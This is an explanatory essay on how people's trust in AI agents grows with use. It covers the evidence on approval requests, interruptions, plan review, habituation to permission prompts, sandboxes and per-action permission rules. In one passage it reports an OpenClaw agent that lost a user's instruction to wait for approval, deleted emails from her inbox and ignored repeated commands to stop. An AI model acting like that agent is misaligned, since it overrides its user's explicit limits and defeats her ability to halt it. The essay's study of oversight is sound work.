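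The obvious explanation for the increase is that trust grows with use. Anthropic points out that the increase is gradual, which is consistent with trust building slowly, and people do seem to revise their beliefs about an AI more slowly than the evidence warrants. But Anthropic also acknowledges that some users may just have been slow to change a default setting that didn't suit them.

The experienced users may also have been different from the start. The comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had to average about five a day. Such keen users may have been more willing to let an agent run on its own from their first week, and anyone whose files it had ruined had probably stopped using it before reaching that point.

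Even if the same people did become less cautious, they may have had good reason to, because a long run without failures is evidence that the agent is reliable. After 50 sessions without a serious failure, a user can be 95% confident only that failures happen in fewer than about 6% of sessions. After 750, the limit falls to about 0.4%. These figures assume that the agent stays equally reliable and that the user would notice a failure. The translator, who files one return a year, would need 50 years to collect as many observations as a heavy Claude Code user collects in ten days.

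Programmers can also undo most of what an agent does to their code. In a separate sample of almost a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. People who stop approving code edits, where a mistake does little harm, might still want to approve every payment.

### Watching and stepping in

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience, moving from approving each step, which rarely leaves a need to interrupt, to letting it run and stepping in when something needs correcting.

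The two readings are compatible, since people have to trust an agent somewhat to let it start without approval. They differ on whether people still pay attention afterwards. The rise in interruptions suggests that many users do, but it doesn't show that they become more watchful with experience. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each step and 21% when the agent runs freely, and these habits never change. If the share of work done with automatic approval rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate still rises from 5% to 9%, as Anthropic observed. To find out whether attention fades, Anthropic would have to compare new and experienced users who all have automatic approval turned on.

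People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason was to give the agent missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Someone who stops an agent because it is slow may not be checking whether it is about to delete the wrong folder.

Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over the same period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The staff supervised the agent less as it became more competent, as would be expected if they were learning reasonably, although they were using their own company's product.

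Later figures suggest that users pay more attention to some decisions than to others. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. They may approve actions partly out of habit, but most actions are harmless and deserve approval. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, not because they fear harm. Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing the approval requests, so it had an interest in showing that the requests achieved little.

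Some users may have given up more control than they realised. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to permit almost anything. A Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger, for example, so a rule that allows Python is broader than it sounds. A user who writes such a rule to avoid repeated questions hasn't necessarily decided to trust the agent with everything the rule permits.

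Defaults now make behaviour even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic began starting new Claude Code sessions on most of its plans in a mode where an automated check, instead of the user, reviews each action. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. New users can now let an agent act without approving each action even if they never chose that setting, so the number of people who do this is now a weak measure of trust.

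### Bigger tasks and fewer reviews

In OpenAI's data, people gave agents larger tasks over time. Johnston and colleagues used an AI classifier to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

The twelvefold rise is in how much people delegate, which doesn't show how closely they supervise the work. A programmer can hand over a day's work and then read every line of the result. The comparison is also between months, not between beginners and experienced users, and both the models and the mix of users changed in between. People who make more requests are also more likely to make at least one very large one. So the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became bolder about any given task, though one this large probably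 reflects some real change in what they were willing to hand over.

Data from the code editor Cursor relate more directly to approval. Gergely reports in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that the share of Cursor's developers who let agents save changes to a project without a manual step rose from 10% to around 40% in a month. However, the newsletter's heading describes the figure as a share of changes. If the heading is right, a few heavy users could have caused much of the jump, because the most active 10% of Cursor users account for nearly two-thirds of all the text its models process.

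Gergely links the jump to the release of two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If that is right, people relaxed because they had new evidence that agents were competent, not just because they had grown familiar with them. But in Claude Code, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, without jumping when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed too. The typical turn, though, stayed at around 45 seconds.

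### Confidence in work that is wrong

Experience with an agent can justify less caution only if people notice when it fails. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 professionals at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model with the same AI agent, predicting which employees were likely to leave a firm.

The data had no record of who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute. The trap was that the agent, unless told otherwise, built the substitute from the same information it then used to make predictions. The resulting model seemed to be about 90% accurate or better, but the figure was meaningless because the model was in effect predicting its own inputs. Of the 15 people who produced a trained model, 11 had this flaw in theirs, and none of the 11 noticed it.

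Before starting, participants rated how much they trusted AI with such work and how comfortable they were delegating it. Those with higher scores were more confident in what they produced (a correlation of 0.68), but the scores did not correlate significantly with how valid the work was. If the translator is like them, she will be more confident in a return when she is more comfortable with her assistant, but the return will be no more likely to be right.

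The sample is too small to say this firmly. With 20 people, the true correlation with confidence could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. Only 17 people's work could be graded for validity, and in a group that small a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate one could have gone undetected. Everyone worked for one company and did one unfamiliar task under time pressure. Participants also completed the trust questionnaires before the task, so the study doesn't show what effect trust earned through good answers would have. Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

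The researchers also compared how involved participants said they liked to be with how involved they actually were. Of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science, seven were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Among the eight experts, three were less involved and five were more involved. Only four of the 20 changed their answer after the session. Participants were describing their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain some of the mismatch. Even so, comparing surveys with usage data can mislead, because people who say they want to approve everything may never have been that careful, even on their first day with an agent.

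Caution can also return when the task changes. One expert told the researchers that in daily work he now reads only summaries of what agents have done, but when he was given an unfamiliar dataset, he went back to exploring it by hand. If other people do the same, a translator who has stopped checking the routine emails her AI assistant writes might still check the first tax return it prepares.

### A test inbox and a real one

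In February 2026, an AI agent deleted emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that Yue had used the agent, OpenClaw, on a test inbox for weeks without trouble before giving it access to her real one. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Yue wrote that she had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

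Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, so the agent had to compress its record of the session to keep working, and it lost her instruction when it did. It then ignored several messages telling it to stop, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that it deleted a large part.

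One case can't show how often this happens. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's first post about it drew close to 10 million views, and few people would have shared a story about an agent that tidied an inbox correctly. But the case does show that an agent can take a harmful action just after building a good record with a user, even an expert one.

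Fading caution only partly explains what happened to Yue. The weeks of success seem to have persuaded her to give the agent access to more, which she called a "rookie mistake", but she still required it to ask first. She misjudged whether it would keep following that instruction in a much longer session, which she couldn't have learned from a small inbox. Even so, her test was much closer to the real task than the translator's month of questions is to filing a return, because it involved the same agent, the same kind of action and the same instruction.

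## Ways to keep trust tied to the task

There are two ways to keep an assistant's good answers from leading a user to delegate too much. One is to correct the user's beliefs about how well the assistant can do the new task. The other is to limit what the assistant can do, so that a mistaken belief does less harm. Yue tried the second when she told her agent to ask before acting, but she set that limit only in the conversation, and the agent lost the instruction. The software that runs an agent can enforce a limit more firmly, for example by blocking every deletion until the user approves it.

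The two kinds of remedy need different tests, because an approval request can prevent a bad payment without changing anyone's trust, and a design that changes trust ratings may not change how people delegate.

### A separate voice for each job

If people pool their experience because one assistant seems to do everything, they might judge each function separately if it had its own identity. Lopez and colleagues tested this with 82 students, who set the lights in four rooms of a simulated house, either with a slider or by asking a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and half had a different named voice in each room. For 12 rounds the automation worked perfectly everywhere. For the next 48 it failed in the living room 40% of the time. These are the averages for the two stages:

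| | Living room (became faulty) | The three reliable rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust out of 100, one voice | 47, then 21 | 46, then 65 |
| Trust out of 100, four voices | 45, then 24 | 45, then 42 |
| Share of rounds automated, one voice | 35%, then 28% | 34%, then 51% |
| Share of rounds automated, four voices | 35%, then 22% | 36%, then 35% |

When all the rooms shared one voice, the living room's failures raised trust in the other rooms, perhaps because they looked better by comparison. In the gauge experiments, a faulty aid instead lowered trust in the reliable aids. With four separate voices, trust in the reliable rooms hardly changed, so separating the voices did keep the living room's failures from affecting it.

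The separate voices may not have improved calibration. The reliable rooms never failed, yet people who heard four voices rated their trust in them at only 42. The rating of 65 from people who heard one voice seems more accurate, even if they reached it in an odd way. Lopez and colleagues consider this interpretation but give more weight to the finding that trust changed in rooms whose performance had stayed the same.

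The effect on behaviour is even less certain, because the number of voices had no statistically reliable effect on how often people used the automation. The averages moved in the same direction as trust, so a larger study might find an effect. For now, there is evidence only that separate voices change ratings. If a company gave the translator a separate "filing agent", she might rate it differently from her usual assistant and still make the same decision about letting it file.

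Failures in this task were also unusually easy to notice and fix, because the assistant announced each one and anyone could quickly set a light by hand. A tax agent that misses an invoice does not report the omission.

A separate identity could mislead the translator if the same model runs both her assistant and the filing agent. If the assistant misunderstands the rule on home offices, the filing agent probably does too, and a different name would make that harder to see. Lopez and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a processing plant is safe only if all its parts work. The plant's operator should lose trust in the whole plant when one part fails.

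### Showing how reliable each function is

A more direct remedy is to tell people how often the system succeeds at each task. Geels and colleagues found with gauges that people given such information still treat several aids largely as one unit. In a 2016 study that Lopez and colleagues describe, Walliser and colleagues gave people feedback on every component. People stopped trusting all the components equally, but the unreliable one still lowered their trust in the others. People watching several aids at once may have had little attention to spare for reliability figures. Someone deciding whether to hand over a single tax return to an AI could make better use of such a figure.

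Research on language models has paid more attention to cues within an answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested how explanations, sources and inconsistencies affect whether people rely on an answer. The assistant in the experiment was right half the time, but participants didn't know this and never learned which answers were right. No known experiment has given people an AI assistant's success rates on several tasks and then recorded which tasks they delegated to it.

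A reliability display for assistants is therefore still a proposal, and its designer would have to choose the number carefully. A company could truthfully advertise the share of fields its agent fills in correctly next to an offer to file, but the translator needs to know the share of returns it gets entirely right, which is lower. An average over test returns also might not apply to a return like hers.

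### Reading the plan first

Many agents describe what they intend to do before they do it. In principle, a user who reads the plan can catch a mistake before it has consequences and learn how far to trust the agent with this particular job.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether this works. In a simulation, 248 people supervised an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo as it carried out six everyday jobs. The agent's plans were flawed for three (exchanging currency, paying off a credit card and booking a television repair) and sound for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip). Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither. Everyone said whether they trusted the plan and, later, the outcome.

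He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when someone trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. In all four groups, people managed this only about half the time. People who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the sound ones and about 87% of the flawed ones, so their trust hardly depended on whether a plan was sound. Letting people edit the plans didn't help them tell sound ones from flawed ones.

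The currency plan shows how a flawed plan can look fine. The user wanted to buy euros and also to sell dollars. The plan put both transactions in a single step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it never made the second. Readers could see the problem only if they remembered from the tutorial how the agent turned steps into actions. He et al. suspect that the plans' clear structure made them seem trustworthy. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

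Editing improved some plans and made others worse. On the currency job, it raised the success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. On the alarm job, where the plan had been sound, it lowered the rate from around 92% to around 79%. Approving each action helped most on the trip job. The agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people who could step in raised the success rate from about 5% to over 20%. Across all six jobs, the agent succeeded 54% of the time with no involvement and 56% when people could both edit the plan and approve actions, a difference that could easily be chance. Involvement also took more mental effort, and people who could intervene were less confident in the plan or its execution.

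GPT-3.5-turbo is very old, and a current agent would write far fewer flawed plans. But that doesn't make people better at recognising the flawed ones, which may be harder to find when they are rare. The agent also failed on about a third of the jobs for which it had a top-rated plan. If the translator's assistant proposed to collect her invoices, add up her income, apply the deductions and file, the plan would look right even if the assistant went on to miss some invoices.

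### Making people stop and think

Designers can also require users to think before accepting a plan. Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that forcing people to think could make them less likely to follow an AI's bad advice, but people tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer work in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. A second had to say what would happen if an important step changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

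The only reliable difference was between people prompted to look for assumptions, who accepted flawed work least often, and people asked the what-if question, who accepted it most often. Neither group differed reliably from people given no prompt, so the paper's conclusion that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance is stronger than its evidence. A further analysis, adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, even associated the assumptions prompt with less accurate feedback than no prompt. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, although it was associated with the worst results. *Who Does What?* (2026) also notes studies in which forced reflection made people rely on automation more. A prompt to think may still be worth having before an important action, but users liking it doesn't show that it works.

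### When to ask

An approval gate makes the agent stop until the user consents. It can work even if she trusts the agent too much or too little, as long as she notices a bad request. It also addresses the objection of the students who wanted to see an email before OpenClaw sent it. But a gate takes time, and its value depends on where in the task it comes.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images or played a cooking game. When the agent made a mistake, it had to redo everything from that point on. People checked its work either only at the end or also at intermediate points that a formula chose to minimise the expected time. The extra checks reduced the average time from 265 seconds to 229, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

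The time saved came almost entirely from catching early mistakes. Suppose a job has 12 steps of 10 seconds each, and the agent goes wrong at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes 11 steps, which takes 110 seconds. If she checks after step 4, it redoes three, which takes 30 seconds. If the mistake comes at step 11, she finds nothing at step 4, and the check only adds time. In the experiment, intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

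The experiment probably overstates the benefit for a good agent, because six of each person's seven runs contained a mistake. At the per-step accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have had no mistakes, and with a current agent that share should be much higher.

The formula also counts only time, which is a poor measure of the harm from sending a wrong tax return or deleting a file. For high-stakes actions, Zhou and colleagues suggest requiring a check however accurate the agent is. They also suggest letting the agent ask less often as it builds a record on each kind of step. That would tie supervision to the task, because good answers about tax would not reduce the checks on filing. They haven't tested either idea with users, and the second might annoy people at first, because participants expected to need few checks on the shopping job, which seemed easy but which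 the agent often got wrong.

### When asking becomes routine

People who answer the same kind of request many times a day may stop reading the requests. Psychologists call this habituation, and research on browser warnings found it long before AI agents existed.

In a test by Anthropic, according to the software vendor Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%) that an agent asked permission to run. An automated check caught 937 (89%). Early in a session, people blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they blocked only about 5%.

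The fall from 17% to 5% looks like habituation, but habituation doesn't easily explain why the testers were already missing five dangerous commands in six near the start, before they had much time to tire of the requests. Anthropic was also testing its own product, so an independent test would be useful.

With detection rates this low, a gate can be worth almost nothing. In the earlier example with an 80% chance of success, a review that caught nine in ten bad returns raised the expected value of delegating from −10 to +3.2. If the translator caught only 17% of them, the value would be 8 − 14.9 − 3, or −9.9, about the same as with no review. At 5% it would be −12.1, which is worse than with no review. She should do much better than that, since she has time to read her one return a year and knows roughly what she earned, but she can't assume she would catch nine in ten.

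People miss dangerous commands partly because approval requests don't show what the commands will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request had shown a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains, so even a user who reads the whole request doesn't know what she is approving. Incident reports can't show how often such requests lead to harm.

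*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents also approved it more often as they gained experience. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Some reviewers may have become careless, but the agents may also have written better code, or the reviewers may have learned which problems weren't worth raising.

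Some limits don't require any attention from the user. A sandbox is a closed environment where an agent can work but can't reach anything outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says sandboxes are safe but laborious, because someone has to configure each new thing the agent needs. The translator could get much of the same protection by letting the assistant prepare her return but not giving it the login needed to submit the form. She would then submit it herself, which takes a few minutes a year.

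### Rules for types of action

Setting different rules for different kinds of action is less tiring than having an agent ask about everything and safer than never having it ask. A user might let an agent read her calendar freely, require it to ask before spending money, and never let it delete anything. Because she bases these rules on what each action does, they should keep her from letting the agent act just because it gives good answers.

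Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 Americans who didn't work in software supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved or refused every action. For the second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked about the rest. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

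| | Asked about every action | Model chose when to ask | User's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of requests to answer | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approval rate when asked about unrequested actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules had the weakest protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they said yes more often than the other groups did. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, they had approved 133 when asked.

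Part of the difference in approval rates is because the most cautious people had chosen "never" for some actions and so didn't get those requests. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even counting the automatic refusals, 60% of unrequested actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already been careful. Yan's experiment can't confirm this, but people in all three groups felt similarly in control, although one group was much less protected.

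Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes. Most people in every group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, and they may have been glad of the help. Nobody had real money or messages at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Yan also added some people to the rules group later without random assignment, though the result was much the same when they were excluded.

The translator can decide in advance with a rule like "never submit anything to the tax office", while "ask me first" only postpones the decision. Few people in the experiment were willing to decide much in advance. The task required none of the private information that the agent tried to read, so "never" would have done no harm there, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. They had no way of knowing that the information was unnecessary, and a broad "never" can easily block something useful.

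Narrower rules might be easier to commit to. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient and keep asking about new ones. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) describes a system that lets people reuse an approval only within set limits. But in *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn against reading a stable preference into repeated approvals, which may only show that someone is tired of being asked. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, and they also recommend that requests show whether an action is reversible. If a system does learn from approvals, it should at least ask the user to confirm the new rule, as Yan proposes, and preferably at a time when the user isn't tired.

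Rules for single actions can also miss harm that comes from combining them. It may be fine to let an agent read bank records or send emails, but an agent that can do both can email the records to someone else. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this with a display that connects each request to what the agent has already done.

### Keeping what the answers are worth

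The aim should be calibrated trust, and a user who refuses a competent assistant is as badly calibrated as one who trusts an incompetent one. Blocking carry-over completely, by giving the assistant a new identity for every job and hiding its record at all the others, would throw away useful evidence, because models that answer better usually act better too. In the earlier example, good answers raised the translator's estimate for filing from 60% to 68%, so ignoring them would leave the estimate 8 points too low.

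The starting estimate matters less as direct evidence accumulates. With the spread in that example, each estimate has about the same weight as ten observed returns. Suppose the translator gives the assistant her documents from the past five years, and it reproduces all five returns correctly. Starting from 68%, she should expect it to succeed 79% of the time (11.8 out of 15). If she had ignored the answers and started from 60%, she would expect 73% (11 out of 15). An organisation that saw it get 18 of 20 returns right would reach 83% from the first estimate and 80% from the second, so it would lose little by ignoring the answers. The translator has only a few old returns to test, so the answers are more useful to her.

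She would still learn little from testing the assistant on old returns about whether it would wait for her consent once it could submit a real one. If it did well on the test, she could reasonably let it prepare this year's return but keep the login to herself.
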